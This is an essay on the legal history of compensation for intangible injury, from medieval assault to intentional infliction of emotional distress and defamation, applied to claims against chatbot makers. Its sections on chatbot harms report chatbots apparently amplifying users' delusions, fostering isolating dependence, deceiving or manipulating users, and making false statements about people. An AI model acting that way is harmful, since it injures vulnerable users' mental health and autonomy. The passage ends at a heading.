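# How Legal Systems Came to Recognize Intangible Injury, and What That Means for Harm from Conversational AI

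## Kinds of intangible injury and the tests a claim must pass

Intangible injury is harm other than bodily damage or loss of money or property, such as distress, psychiatric illness, a ruined reputation or lost privacy. Courts in the United States, England and elsewhere have compensated some of these injuries for centuries and refused to compensate others until fairly recently. They have done so mostly through tort law, which covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for compensation. In the past few years, people have begun to bring such claims against the makers of conversational AI, which includes chatbots and companion apps that hold open-ended conversations.

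Two hypothetical people talk to the same chatbot most evenings for eight months. One comes to believe that the program is conscious and has picked him for a mission. He stops sleeping and is hospitalized, and a psychiatrist diagnoses a psychotic disorder. The other never loses touch with reality. She lets her friendships lapse, feels wretched on days when she cannot log in, and knows that she depends on the chatbot, but no doctor has ever diagnosed her with a disorder.

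Both have counterparts in the early evidence. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts of harm that a support group had gathered through a web form. Clinicians who coded the accounts found delusions in 102 of them, social isolation in 57% and compulsive use in 13%. People who seek out a support group are not representative of all users, so the figures cannot show how common either pattern is. The coders also agreed only moderately on which accounts described delusions.

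Courts may well treat the two users differently, because a diagnosis gives a judge evidence beyond the plaintiff's own word. English law relies on diagnosis heavily. Matthews (2009), comparing English and American law, explains that a claimant in England who was in no immediate physical danger must show that psychiatric illness was reasonably foreseeable. In the US, the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of common law, which courts often follow but need not, uses the phrase "serious emotional disturbance", which the undiagnosed user could argue covers their injury. The relevant diagnosis would be the psychotic disorder itself, since "AI-associated psychosis" is a descriptive term and not an established diagnosis, according to the literature review *The Parallel Consultation*.

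Medical research has a similar gap. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at one US medical center and found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They included only patients with a documented psychotic disorder, so they could not have counted the second user, however badly off that user was.

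### What a plaintiff has to prove

The ordinary tort claim is negligence, or carelessness. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. In *Hedgepeth v. Whitman Walker Clinic* (2011), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals applied these elements to the claim of Terry Hedgepeth, whose doctor had wrongly told him that he was HIV positive. He believed it for five years, until another clinic corrected the mistake, and he had evidence of severe depression. Judges had already rejected his claim twice because the error never put him in physical danger.

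That objection concerned duty, the point on which claims for mental harm most often fail. A defendant usually has a duty to guard against any harm that a reasonable person would foresee, but courts have held that foreseeability is not enough to create a duty when the only harm is distress. Because a judge decides whether a duty exists, the case can end before a jury hears it. The court in *Hedgepeth* acknowledged that judges had deliberately shaped the law this way to balance competing social interests.

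In an intentional tort, the plaintiff must prove intent or, for some of these torts, recklessness, rather than carelessness. This is hard to prove against a company whose software produced the offending words, but courts have been readier to compensate distress when plaintiffs prove it, partly because a cruel defendant is more to blame than a careless one.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must prove that a product was defective, but in principle need not prove that its maker was careless. The Restatement, as quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), lists defects in manufacture, in design, and in instructions or warnings. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that the difference from negligence can shrink in design cases, because courts may compare the product with alternative designs and so examine the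 maker's choices. They also note that software has features of both a product and a service, and that in cases about services, courts ask whether the provider took reasonable care. A chatbot company therefore has reason to describe what it sells as a service.

*Law Proofing the Future* argues that negligence and product liability already supply the basic tools for dealing with harm from AI. Its examples are self-driving cars, virtual assistants and automated medical equipment, and when a car or a medical device fails, the victim usually has a bodily injury. The argument is weaker for the two users above. Under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the company was careless, but that does little to help them persuade a court that distress is an injury.

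The plaintiff must normally prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not to be true. If jurors think the odds on an element are exactly even, the plaintiff loses.

### Three tests of cause

*CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, mentions an alarm clock whose failure to go off puts its owner at the scene of an accident. A fuller version of this example illustrates all three tests that courts use.

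A woman's clock fails, so she leaves home late, and a driver who is reading a message runs a red light and breaks her leg. The driver's inattention is a but-for cause, meaning the harm would not have happened without it. The failed clock is also a but-for cause, because if it had worked, she would already have been at work.

Now suppose that two inattentive drivers hit her at the same instant, each hard enough to break the leg alone. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have broken the leg anyway. California and some other states avoid this result by asking jurors whether the conduct was a substantial factor, one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. Both drivers meet this test. It is only slightly looser than the but-for test, because outside these double-cause cases, conduct is not a substantial factor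 in California if the same harm would have occurred without it. Under a companion instruction, *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant cannot escape responsibility just because some other person, condition or event was also a substantial factor.

Proximate cause limits how far legal responsibility extends. If the clock failed because its maker was careless, the but-for test is met. Still, a court would almost certainly not make the clockmaker pay for the leg, because a traffic accident is not the kind of harm that makes bad clocks dangerous. California's courts treat this limit as a matter of policy, reasoning that one can trace the causes of any event back indefinitely.

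The wording of a legal test can also mislead juries. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), a 12-year-old who could not swim had drowned on an outing with a friend's family. The jury found the family negligent but decided that the negligence was not a "proximate cause" of the death. The Supreme Court of California thought the instruction had probably misled jurors into looking for the cause nearest in time or space, and disapproved it. The court cited an experiment in which 23% of subjects misunderstood "proximate cause", some taking it to mean "approximate cause". A jury looking for the nearest cause would have trouble with an injury that builds up over months of conversation, where no single message stands out.

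The user with the diagnosis has a clearer injury than the other user, but the company can argue that he would have become ill without the chatbot, even if chatbots can cause psychosis. Bergson and colleagues judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of their 28 patients and had set off new ones in only three. If the jury thinks it as likely as not that he would have become ill anyway, he cannot recover for the onset of the illness, but he may still recover for its worsening. California's rules on toxic exposure, for instance, cover substances that prolonged or aggravated a disease as well as those that caused it.

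### Four routes into the law

The oldest and least controversial way to recover damages for distress is to claim them alongside another recognized injury. Lawyers call these parasitic damages. A person with a broken leg, for example, can claim for pain and anxiety as part of the same award, and the District of Columbia's courts called this well settled in 1896. A pedestrian who jumps clear of a car and has nightmares for a year cannot claim this way, because they have no other injury.

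A second group, the dignitary torts, covers wrongs against a person's honor, privacy or autonomy and does not require physical harm. Rabin's *Emotional Distress in Tort Law* (2009) traces assault and false imprisonment back at least to medieval times, and defamation to English church courts before the sixteenth century. In these torts the violation itself counts as the injury, and in some defamation cases a court will presume damages without proof of any loss. But distress alone is not enough, and the plaintiff must show a narrowly defined wrong, such as a false statement about her to somebody else.

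Courts recognized distress as an injury in its own right much later, and they required claims to meet a threshold. For intentional infliction of emotional distress, which the American Law Institute recognized in 1948, the plaintiff must prove "extreme and outrageous conduct" as well as severe distress. For negligent infliction, which covers careless conduct, the thresholds vary from state to state. The US Supreme Court identified three main tests in *Consolidated Rail Corporation v. Gottshall* (1994). Courts might require that the plaintiff suffered a physical impact, was in danger of one, or saw a close relative hurt. Nearly all states then allowed the claim in some form.

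*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) goes too far in concluding that a user whom an AI companion has isolated and made depressed has only one viable tort claim, the one for outrageous conduct. A negligence claim may also be viable. Hedgepeth won his appeal on one, although he had suffered no physical impact and had not been in physical danger. The court recognized a duty where the defendant's relationship with the plaintiff necessarily involves the plaintiff's emotional well-being and carelessness is especially likely to cause serious distress. That case involved a doctor and patient, and the court warned that not every relationship would qualify. Whether a company that sells companionship has such a relationship with its users is an open question, but the argument is more promising for a dependent user of a companion app than for somebody who uses a chatbot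 to fix spreadsheets.

Legislatures opened the fourth route. A statute can set a fixed sum for each violation or let a public authority collect a penalty, so nobody has to put a value on anyone's feelings. Knox and colleagues list state laws against unfair and deceptive practices, a California law that requires companion chatbots to notify users that they are not human, and an investigation by the Texas attorney general into whether companies were passing off chatbots as mental health care. But liability depends on the wording of the statute, so a company that gives every required notice may comply in full while a user grows steadily more dependent. A public penalty also need not go to the person who was hurt.

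### Why courts have been cautious

Judges have given the same three reasons for limiting these claims for over a century. The first is fraud. In 1896 the District of Columbia's appeals court rejected a claim for damage to a woman's nerves, while accepting that she might be honest, because such claims were "easy of simulation" and hard to disprove. The requirement of a physical impact was supposed to screen out false claims, but it did so poorly. One court found that surgical gauze left in a patient satisfied it. By 1990 the District of Columbia had dropped the requirement, reasoning that doctors could now find objective signs of mental harm. Chatbot cases add a written log of the conversation, which older cases seldom had, but the log is better evidence of what the user read and typed than of what the user felt.

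Unlimited liability is a more lasting worry than false claims, because it would remain even if every plaintiff were truthful. In *Gottshall*, the Supreme Court was concerned about genuine claims from the essentially unlimited number of people whom one careless act might distress. Rabin separates two fears that judges tend to conflate. One is of an endless stream of similar lawsuits, and the other is of a single event so large that the damages exhaust the money available, as happened with asbestos, and leave too little for people who are physically ill. The resulting limits can look arbitrary. A passenger on an airplane that dives and then levels out may recover for fright, while somebody who has unknowingly drunk contaminated water and expects to fear cancer for decades usually cannot. A court in 1939 bluntly stated the value behind such limits, defending "the privilege of being careless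 whether we inflict mental distress on our neighbors." A widely used chatbot revives both of the fears Rabin describes. Morrin and colleagues cite a figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026, and a single flawed update can reach them all.

The third reason is that intangible injury is hard to value in money. A surgeon's bill has a total, but a court complained in 1929 that an impaired nervous system offers no practical standard of measurement. This is the weakest of the three reasons, because juries put a figure on pain and anxiety whenever a plaintiff also has a broken bone, and the fracture doesn't make that figure easier to work out.

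### Harms alleged against conversational AI

The complaints so far fall into six groups. Most are allegations that no court has yet tested.

- Psychiatric illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced suits in October 2026 on behalf of two people who say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic.
- Distress. Participants in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of transcripts, described a mixture of betrayal, hope and lingering affection toward the chatbot.
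- Dependence. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating heavy use as a possible behavioral addiction. Theirs is a viewpoint article, and the idea has no settled medical standing.
- False statements about people. OpenAI has faced a defamation suit in Georgia, in which, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the company argued that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements.
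- Manipulation. Knox and colleagues count deception and reduced autonomy as harms in themselves. The victim may feel perfectly content, which leaves a court with no distress to measure.
- The grief of relatives. Family members, partners and others wrote 90 of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, and four of those accounts described a death by suicide. Unless a wrongful-death statute gives them a claim, relatives have a hard road in the United States, where courts usually compensate only close family who saw a serious physical injury happen. A parent who hears the news afterward is, as Rabin observes, just as foreseeable a victim.

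## Insult and deliberate cruelty, 1348 to 2015

By the middle of the fourteenth century, English courts were awarding money for affronts that caused no bodily injury. Ames, Smith and Pound (1919), in *A Selection of Cases on the Law of Torts*, print a case from 1348 or 1349 in which a man known only as W. de S. came to a tavern at night to buy wine, found the door closed, and beat on it with a hatchet. The owner's wife put her head out of a window and told him to stop, and he swung the hatchet at her and missed. The jurors thought he had committed no wrong because he had done no harm. Chief Justice Thorpe held that the assault was itself a harm and told them to set damages. They chose half a mark, or six shillings and eight pence.

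Assault in this sense means making somebody expect an immediate blow. It is a dignitary tort, so the victim can recover even without lasting distress. Judges kept it narrow. A threat to come back next week, or a cruel lie, was not an assault. In 1669 a man put his hand on his sword and told another that he would not take such language from him if the judges were not in town. The court found no assault, because the judges were in town and his words implied that he would not strike. In 1830 a man at a parish meeting advanced on the chairman with a clenched fist until a churchwarden stopped him. The jury found an assault and awarded the chairman one shilling. In the 1850s a tradesman won a farthing, a quarter of a penny, after his business partner's workmen rolled up their sleeves and threatened to break his neck. Jurors evidently accepted that a threat was a legal wrong but did not think it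 caused much loss.

Roman law went further. Justinian's sixth-century textbook, translated by Moyle (1913) as *The Institutes of Justinian*, lists injury, or *iniuria*, beside theft, robbery and wrongful damage. According to the publisher's account of *Iniuria and the Common Law* (2013), *iniuria* began as assault and by the first century CE covered defamation, insult and invasion of privacy. Roman jurists defined it by the word *contumelia*, which modern scholars have often translated as contempt. Drevikovsky (2023), in *Nascitur ex contumelia*, examined every surviving use of the word from before 300 CE and concluded that it meant a degradation of a free citizen's honor, measured by Roman standards of rank. If that is right, a Roman judge needed to know the victim's standing but, like an English judge asking whether a hatchet had been swung, did not need to determine anyone's state of mind.

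### Mental pain and parasitic damages

English common law had no general remedy for insult. Lord Wensleydale explained why in the House of Lords in 1861, in a sentence that lawyers quoted for the next century. The case was *Lynch v. Knight*, in which a wife sued a man whose story about her past had led her husband to send her away. "Mental pain or anxiety the law cannot value," Wensleydale said, and the law did not pretend to redress it when the unlawful act caused nothing else. In the rest of the sentence, which lawyers often leave out, he said that where the act has also caused material damage, a jury can hardly be expected to overlook the victim's feelings.

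Together, the two halves make up the rule on parasitic damages, which allows damages for distress only when some other wrong is proved. The word "parasitic" comes from a 1906 treatise by Thomas Street, who predicted that courts would later accept the harms they then treated as parasitic as independent grounds of liability. Goodrich (1922), in *Emotional Disturbance as Legal Damage*, thought Wensleydale saw mental pain as hidden in a person's consciousness and too elusive for practical judges to handle. Proof of another wrong indirectly answered that worry because, as Theis (1978) explains in *The Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*, lawyers took it as some assurance that the distress was genuine.

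Judges who sympathized with a plaintiff therefore looked for another wrong, however slight. *Reformulating Outrage* (Fraker, 2008) collects examples. A New York court in 1851 treated insults shouted from the sidewalk as a trespass on the plaintiff's property. In a 1937 Georgia case, an insurance adjuster berated a sick woman in a hospital and tossed a coin onto her bed. The court made him pay for her distress on the ground that the coin had injured her. The torts scholar William Prosser later called the official wrong in such cases a peg on which to hang the mental damages.

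Passengers could sue over an insult without also proving an established tort. From 1823, when a federal court in Massachusetts ruled against a ship's captain, American judges held carriers liable for insulting passengers, and they later extended the rule to hotels, theaters and telegraph offices. Fraker found that courts imposed liability for words as mild as "cheap skate" and "dead-beat". Theis argues that these decisions never supported a general right to courtesy, because passengers had paid for decent treatment and often could not get away. Subscribers to a companion app have also paid for kind words, but they can close the app more easily than a passenger can leave a ship.

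### The false report of an accident

In the late 1890s a man named Downton told a Mrs. Wilkinson, as a practical joke, that her husband had been "smashed up" in an accident and was lying at Leytonstone with both legs broken. He said she should take a cab at once, with two pillows, and bring him home. The shock made her vomit, for a time threatened her sanity, and left her ill for weeks, although she had been healthy and was not prone to nervous trouble. She won a verdict of a little over £100, and in *Wilkinson v. Downton* (1897) Mr. Justice Wright of the Queen's Bench Division had to find a legal basis for it.

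Wright readily allowed one shilling and ten pence halfpenny of the total, which Mrs. Wilkinson had spent on railway fares for people she sent to Leytonstone, because a person who lies to make somebody act must pay for the resulting loss. He doubted that this rule covered her illness, which came from hearing the lie and not from acting on it, so he gave a new ground for liability. Downton had wilfully done something "calculated to cause physical harm", meaning likely to cause it, and had in fact harmed her. Downton had not wanted to make her ill, but Wright imputed the intention to him because such a statement, made suddenly and with apparent seriousness, would gravely affect almost anyone.

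Two precedents weighed against the claim. In one, the Privy Council, the final court of appeal for British colonies, had refused damages for illness that followed a fright caused by carelessness. Wright replied that Downton had acted wilfully, not carelessly, and that an Irish court had already declined to follow the decision. The other, *Allsop v. Allsop* (1860), troubled him more because the House of Lords had approved it in *Lynch*. In *Allsop*, a married woman had fallen ill after hearing a slander about her chastity, and the judges held that illness was not the kind of loss that her claim for slander required. Wright read this as a rule about slander alone, based on a lack of precedent and a fear of endless trivial suits. He also imagined someone falsely telling a dangerously ill patient that the doctor had given him a day to live. If the shock killed the patient, Wright thought, the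 speaker might be guilty of homicide, and it would be odd to deny damages to a patient who survived in a worse state. He admitted that the case before him had no precedent.

Wright compensated Mrs. Wilkinson for an illness, which he classed as physical harm. An Arizona law review comment on *Lucchesi v. Frederic N. Stimmell, M.D., Ltd* (1987) overstates his decision when it describes him as having compensated emotional suffering without any traditional tort to support it. If Mrs. Wilkinson had spent an afternoon distressed by the belief that her husband was crippled, but had not fallen ill, Wright's reasoning would have given her only the railway fares.

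### How the American tort came about

American courts were reaching similar results under various names. In Alabama in 1906, a woman recovered from a debt collector whose threats in her home had led to a miscarriage. In Maryland in 1931, a grocer's customer recovered for the effects of unwrapping a package and finding a dead rat instead of a loaf of bread. Yet under section 46 of the American Law Institute's first Restatement, issued in 1934, a person who intended to cause only emotional disturbance was not liable for the distress or for bodily harm that unexpectedly followed from it.

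Law professors attacked this section almost at once. Calvert Magruder published a survey of the decisions in 1936, and Prosser followed in 1939 with an article in which he announced "a new tort". He wanted to limit it to outrageous conduct and extreme suffering, remarking that if people could sue whenever somebody hurt their feelings, everyone would be in court twice a week. In 1948 the Institute reversed itself. The new section 46 made a person liable for intentionally causing severe distress without a privilege to do so, and did not mention outrage.

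*State Rubbish Collectors Association v. Siliznoff* (1952) was the best-known early test of the new section. Members of a California garbage collectors' association threatened to beat up John Siliznoff, damage his truck and put him out of business unless he paid for an account he had taken from one of them. He signed promissory notes and became ill from fright. When he did not pay, the association sued, and he counterclaimed for his distress. He could not prove an assault, because the threats concerned the future, but the Supreme Court of California upheld his award. Justice Roger Traynor argued that jurors know from their own lives what feelings follow from what conduct, but are much less reliable on the difficult medical question of whether those feelings caused a physical illness. Requiring a bodily symptom therefore made the jury's job harder and did little to expose liars.

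By 1957 the Institute's drafters thought the tort was growing too fast and needed limits. Prosser was in charge of the second Restatement. Its section 46, published in 1965, required "extreme and outrageous conduct" and extended liability to people who caused severe distress recklessly. Theis complains that the drafters made law here more than they restated it, and Fraker's history gives the complaint some support. Many of the early decisions that Prosser and Magruder relied on concerned insults, threats and indignities, which are not enough for liability under the official comments of 1965.

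Courts adopted the section anyway. In *Harris v. Jones* (1977), the Court of Appeals of Maryland counted 37 jurisdictions that recognized the tort and set out its four elements. By 2006 the Institute could cite cases from all fifty states.

- The defendant acted intentionally or recklessly. That covers a person who wants to cause severe distress, one who knows that it is substantially certain to follow, and one who deliberately disregards a high probability of it.
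- The conduct was extreme and outrageous, which in the words of the Restatement's comments means "utterly intolerable in a civilized community".
- The conduct caused the distress.
- The distress was severe. Judges look at how intense it was and how long it lasted, and ask whether a reasonable person could be expected to endure it.

Under the comments, merely unkind behavior can become outrageous if the person responsible abuses a position of power over the victim or knows that the victim is unusually susceptible to distress, for example because of a mental condition. Both circumstances were present in *Alcorn v. Anbro Engineering* (1970), in which the Supreme Court of California allowed a claim by a Black employee whose employer had abused him with a racial slur and fired him. A user who has told a chatbot the history of her illness might rely on the rule about known susceptibility, but she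 would probably have to show that people at the company knew of the illness, not only that the software had stored what she typed.

### The mocked employee

William Harris, 26, had stuttered all his life and had worked at General Motors for eight years. Over five months in 1975 his supervisor, H. Robert Jones, approached him and mimicked his stutter more than 30 times, sometimes shaking his head up and down as Harris did when he struggled with a word. Two or three times a week Jones told him not to get nervous. When Harris asked for a transfer, Jones refused, called him a troublemaker and imitated the way he pronounced "committeeman", the title of the man who handled employees' grievances. Harris filed two grievances. Each time the company told Jones to behave and marked the matter as settled.

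A jury awarded Harris $3,500 in compensation and $15,000 in punitive damages against both Jones and the company. Harris lost all of it on appeal. The Court of Appeals of Maryland accepted the new tort and found it "crystal clear" that Jones had acted intentionally, but held that no jury could reasonably have found Harris's distress severe.

Harris's claim was weakened because he had been unwell before Jones began mocking him. He had seen a doctor for his nerves for six years, and during the five months of mockery he saw the doctor once and received pills, as he had before. He testified that he had been "shaken up" and had felt like crawling into a hole. His wife described drinking, violence at home and a separation, but she dated them to November 1974, several months before the harassment started. Harris said that his stutter had become worse, but the jury heard no evidence of how much worse.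 The judges concluded that the evidence did not show how intense his distress was or how long it lasted.

They had a high standard in mind. Their example of severe distress was a Tennessee case in which a hospital had shown a mother the body of her newborn child in a jar of formaldehyde. Their example of distress that fell short was that of an Illinois man whose brother had deliberately not told him that their mother had died.

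Many of the people who say a chatbot harmed them will have Harris's problem, because their distress built up gradually on top of an older illness. The user from the opening example who has lost touch with her friends but has never seen a doctor would have a weaker case than Harris, who at least had a prescription. She would need witnesses or records to show what her life was like before the chatbot and how it changed. Her conversation logs could help show how long she used it each day.

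### Outrage as a substitute for medical proof

The comments to section 46 suggest an argument that might have saved Harris's claim. They require proof of severe distress but say that outrageous conduct is often important evidence of it. This follows from Traynor's reasoning in *Siliznoff*. If a man tells a mother that her child is dead, a jury doesn't need a psychiatrist to believe that she suffered. The tort can therefore do without a diagnosis or a bodily symptom, both of which the law of negligence has often required. Siliznoff won without a psychiatrist, so White, a legal historian, overstates the role of medicine in *A Lost Search for a Generic Tort Action Protecting "Peace of Mind"* when he writes that these claims typically required testimony from a mental health professional and could not have gone forward without it.

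In *Harris*, however, the judges did not decide whether Jones's conduct was outrageous, because they thought the evidence of distress was too weak for it to matter. They did not ask whether 30 episodes of mockery by a supervisor who knew about the disability were themselves some evidence of Harris's distress. Arguably, they did not follow the Restatement they were adopting. A plaintiff who relies on outrageous conduct instead of medical evidence to prove distress needs a judge who will consider the conduct and the distress together.

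Outrage is also an imprecise standard. The test many judges recite, quoted in the *Lucchesi* comment, is whether an average member of the community would exclaim "Outrageous!" on hearing the facts. In 1971 the Supreme Court of Oregon complained that the Restatement's phrases set inconsistent standards. It said many people would call conduct outrageous that others would call merely rude, while "utterly intolerable in a civilized community" would exclude much conduct that should count. The judge first decides whether reasonable people could find the conduct outrageous, and if so, the jury decides whether it was. Judges have often used this power to reject claims, finding no outrage in a wrongful attempt at foreclosure accompanied by abuse, or in a letter telling a paraplegic employee that his job had been created for him because of his handicap.

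Courts openly call intentional infliction of emotional distress a disfavored tort. Fraker quotes judges applying the law of Virginia, New York and Kansas who use that word or something close to it, and an Alabama court that reserved the tort for "the most egregious circumstances". He thinks courts disfavor it because distress is intangible and extremely common, so a tort without strict limits would reach into every quarrel. Some states, including Texas, allow the claim only as a "gap-filler" when no other tort covers the conduct, but most let a plaintiff plead it alongside other claims. The difference matters little if she wins on another claim, since she can recover compensation only once, but it can matter a great deal if damages on that other claim are capped.

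Fraker would drop the requirement of severe distress and rename the tort "harassment". Courts would ask instead whether the conduct was of a kind to cause severe distress, much as they ask in an assault case whether the gesture would make a person expect a blow. On this approach Harris would probably have kept his $3,500, because the court would not have had to compare his nervous condition in 1975 with his condition in 1974. Theis, writing 30 years earlier, wanted to narrow recovery by compensating distress only when it concerned something the law already protects, such as a person's safety, family or property. He cites parents who sued their daughter for sending out wedding invitations in their name. Their distress may have been severe, but they had no right to stop people from assuming that they approved of the groom. Theis's rule would explain *Wilkinson* and *Siliznoff*, but it would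 leave the victim of months of deliberate humiliation without a remedy, and Theis concedes that the traditional rule would seem hardhearted in a case like *Alcorn*.

### Whether recklessness should be enough

Crump, in *Rethinking Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress*, argues that the Institute was wrong to include recklessness. He accepts that knowledge can count as intent. An arsonist who burns a building for the insurance money, knowing that people inside will die, intends their deaths even if he regrets them. Recklessness covers more conduct. Under the third Restatement, a person is reckless if he knows of a risk, or knows facts that make it obvious, and fails to take a precaution so slight compared with the danger that the failure shows indifference. Crump's test case is the end of a love affair. The person who leaves knows that the other may be badly hurt, and may well handle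 the breakup clumsily. Crump fears that a recklessness standard would let the jilted partner take the case to a jury, or at least force the one who left to spend thousands of dollars on pretrial proceedings.

The example proves less than Crump thinks, because the jilted partner must also show outrageous conduct, and few judges would find it in an awkward breakup. He fairly calls the requirement of outrage ambiguous, but the 1965 comments exclude conduct that is merely inconsiderate and unkind, and judges can dismiss weak cases on that ground before a jury hears them.

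The stronger reason to keep recklessness is that people who cause terrible distress are often after something else. The Maryland court took its four elements from *Womack v. Eldridge* (1974), a Virginia case about an investigator who tricked a man into letting her have his photograph so that a defense lawyer could show it to the victims in a child molesting case, in the hope that they would pick out the wrong man. They did not, but the police questioned him, he had to appear in court repeatedly, and he became depressed and anxious that people would suspect him. The investigator was not trying to upset him. She may have known that she would, in which case Crump would also hold her liable, but a plaintiff has a much better chance of proving that such a person ignored an obvious risk.

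A company that makes a chatbot is in a similar position, since it wants subscribers and has no interest in making them miserable. If it knew from its own data that some users were becoming ill, and could have reduced the risk cheaply, a plaintiff could call that recklessness, but it would be very hard to call it a desire to cause distress. Recklessness alone does not make a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress easy to win. A federal judge in Florida dismissed one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit brought by the mother of a boy who died after long conversations with a companion chatbot.

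### Outrage and free speech

Most of the conduct in these cases consists of words, and for a long time American lawyers saw no constitutional problem with that. White recounts that in the early 1940s Prosser hoped the new tort would absorb the law of privacy, so that one action would protect "peace of mind". Other scholars were still proposing something similar in the 1960s. In 1964 the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment limits state courts in private defamation lawsuits, and over the next two decades it extended such limits to other torts involving hurtful words. White thinks these rulings checked an expansion that had been well under way.

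*Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) extended the limit to intentional infliction. The magazine had printed a parody of a liquor advertisement in which Jerry Falwell, a nationally known minister, appeared to describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the parody for fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award. It held that a public figure cannot recover for distress caused by a publication unless the publication contains a false statement of fact, made knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Court reasoned that political cartoonists often mean to wound, and that "outrageousness" is so subjective that jurors could use it to punish opinions they disliked. Outrage can stand in for medical evidence because it relies on jurors'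 own reactions, but that reliance made it unacceptable as a limit on public debate.

Albert Snyder was a private citizen whose son, a Marine, was killed in Iraq. Members of the Westboro Baptist Church picketed the son's funeral in Maryland in 2006 with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". Snyder sued under the tort that the state's highest court had adopted in *Harris*. Unlike Harris, he had expert witnesses, who testified that the protest had led to severe depression and aggravated his existing health problems. The jury awarded him $10.9 million, but he too lost everything on appeal. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that the First Amendment protected the picketers' speech, even though the jury had found it outrageous. The speech concerned matters of public interest, such as the morals of the country and homosexuality in the military, and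 took place on public land where the picketers had a right to be. They had stood about 1,000 feet from the church and followed police instructions. Snyder saw only the tops of the signs that day and read them on the television news that night. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, considered the protest a vicious attack on a private family burying its son.

*Snyder* depends on the subject of the speech and where it took place. The Court repeated that speech on purely private matters receives less protection, because restricting it poses less danger to public debate. A companion app's conversation with one user about that user's marriage is private in both subject and setting, unlike the picketing in *Snyder*. A company could therefore rely on the decision less than a newspaper or magazine publisher could, even if a court accepted that the app's output was speech.

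### England in 2015

English judges rarely used *Wilkinson v. Downton* in the century after Wright decided it, and the UK Supreme Court redefined the tort in *Rhodes v. OPO* (2015). James Rhodes, a concert pianist, had written a memoir about the sexual abuse he suffered as a child and the mental illness that followed. His former wife sued on behalf of their young son, who had several developmental conditions, and offered expert evidence that reading the book would harm him severely. The Court of Appeal had barred Rhodes from publishing the more graphic passages until trial, but the Supreme Court lifted the ban.

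Lady Hale and Lord Toulson, who wrote the main judgment, required words or conduct directed at the claimant, without justification or reasonable excuse. Rhodes had dedicated the book to his son but written it for the public, and he was entitled to tell his own story. They also required an actual intention to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress. A court may infer that intention from the facts but may no longer impute it as a matter of law, as Wright had done. They rejected recklessness, partly because the word has several shades of meaning. The claimant must also have suffered physical harm or a recognized psychiatric illness. Downton would almost certainly still lose under these rules, since he plainly meant to horrify Mrs. Wilkinson, even if only as a joke.

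A chatbot's messages would meet the requirement that conduct be directed at the claimant more easily than a book does, because the software writes them for one person. The requirement of intention is much harder to meet. An English claimant would have to prove that somebody at the company meant to cause severe distress, whereas an American could win by proving that the company recklessly disregarded a high probability of it. Under *Rhodes*, an English user who suffered months of misery but no psychiatric illness would have no claim, even against a person who had tormented her on purpose.

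## Defamation, privacy and harm presumed without proof, to 2019

English courts have treated damaged reputations much more generously than distress. For centuries they awarded money for libel, which is defamation in writing or some other lasting form, without asking whether it had done any harm. Slander is defamation by speech. English judges still use Lord Atkin's 1936 working definition of defamatory words as those that tend to lower a person "in the estimation of right-thinking members of society generally".

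To win a defamation case in the United States, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about her and communicated it to at least one other person, which the law calls publication. The defendant must have been at fault, usually by being at least careless about the truth, and must have had no privilege, such as the one that protects witnesses in court. For some spoken statements, the plaintiff must also prove a financial loss.

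Defamation requires publication, so a lie told only to its victim does not qualify. If a chatbot tells a user false and degrading things about himself and nobody else reads them, he has no defamation claim, although a false statement to him about his neighbor might give the neighbor one.

### Why courts presumed the loss

Wade observed in *Defamation and the Right of Privacy* that libel and slander have completely separate origins, which Lord Sumption described in the UK Supreme Court's *Lachaux v Independent Print Ltd* (2019). Libel came from the disciplinary powers of the church courts and the criminal powers of Star Chamber, a royal court. Neither existed mainly to compensate victims, which may be why neither developed a measure of loss. Most slander claims grew out of an ordinary common-law action, so the plaintiff had to prove special damage, meaning a financial loss caused by the words.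 Neither hurt feelings nor a damaged reputation alone was enough.

Slander claimants usually had to prove special damage, but judges exempted accusations of crime, accusations of certain infectious diseases, and words that injured people in their trade or office. In 1891 Parliament added accusations of unchastity against a woman, 31 years after *Allsop v. Allsop* held that illness caused by such an accusation was not special damage. In these cases, and in every libel, courts presumed that the words had injured the claimant's reputation, and the defendant could not rebut the presumption. A newspaper might reduce the damages by showing that hardly anyone had read an article or that no reader had believed it, but the article was still a libel.

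Defenders of the presumption argued that such statements are virtually certain to do serious harm and that the harm is extremely difficult to prove, as the US Supreme Court summarized in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978). If a newspaper calls a bookkeeper a thief and twelve employers then reject her, she can seldom find out which of them had read the article, or which would otherwise have hired her. Lord Hailsham also argued in 1972 that a libel can resurface years later, and that the victim will then need an award large enough to convince a bystander that the charge was baseless.

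The difficulty of proof and the need for vindication both concern what other people think of the victim. Libel damages also covered her hurt feelings, but only when they accompanied an injury to her reputation.

### The right to privacy

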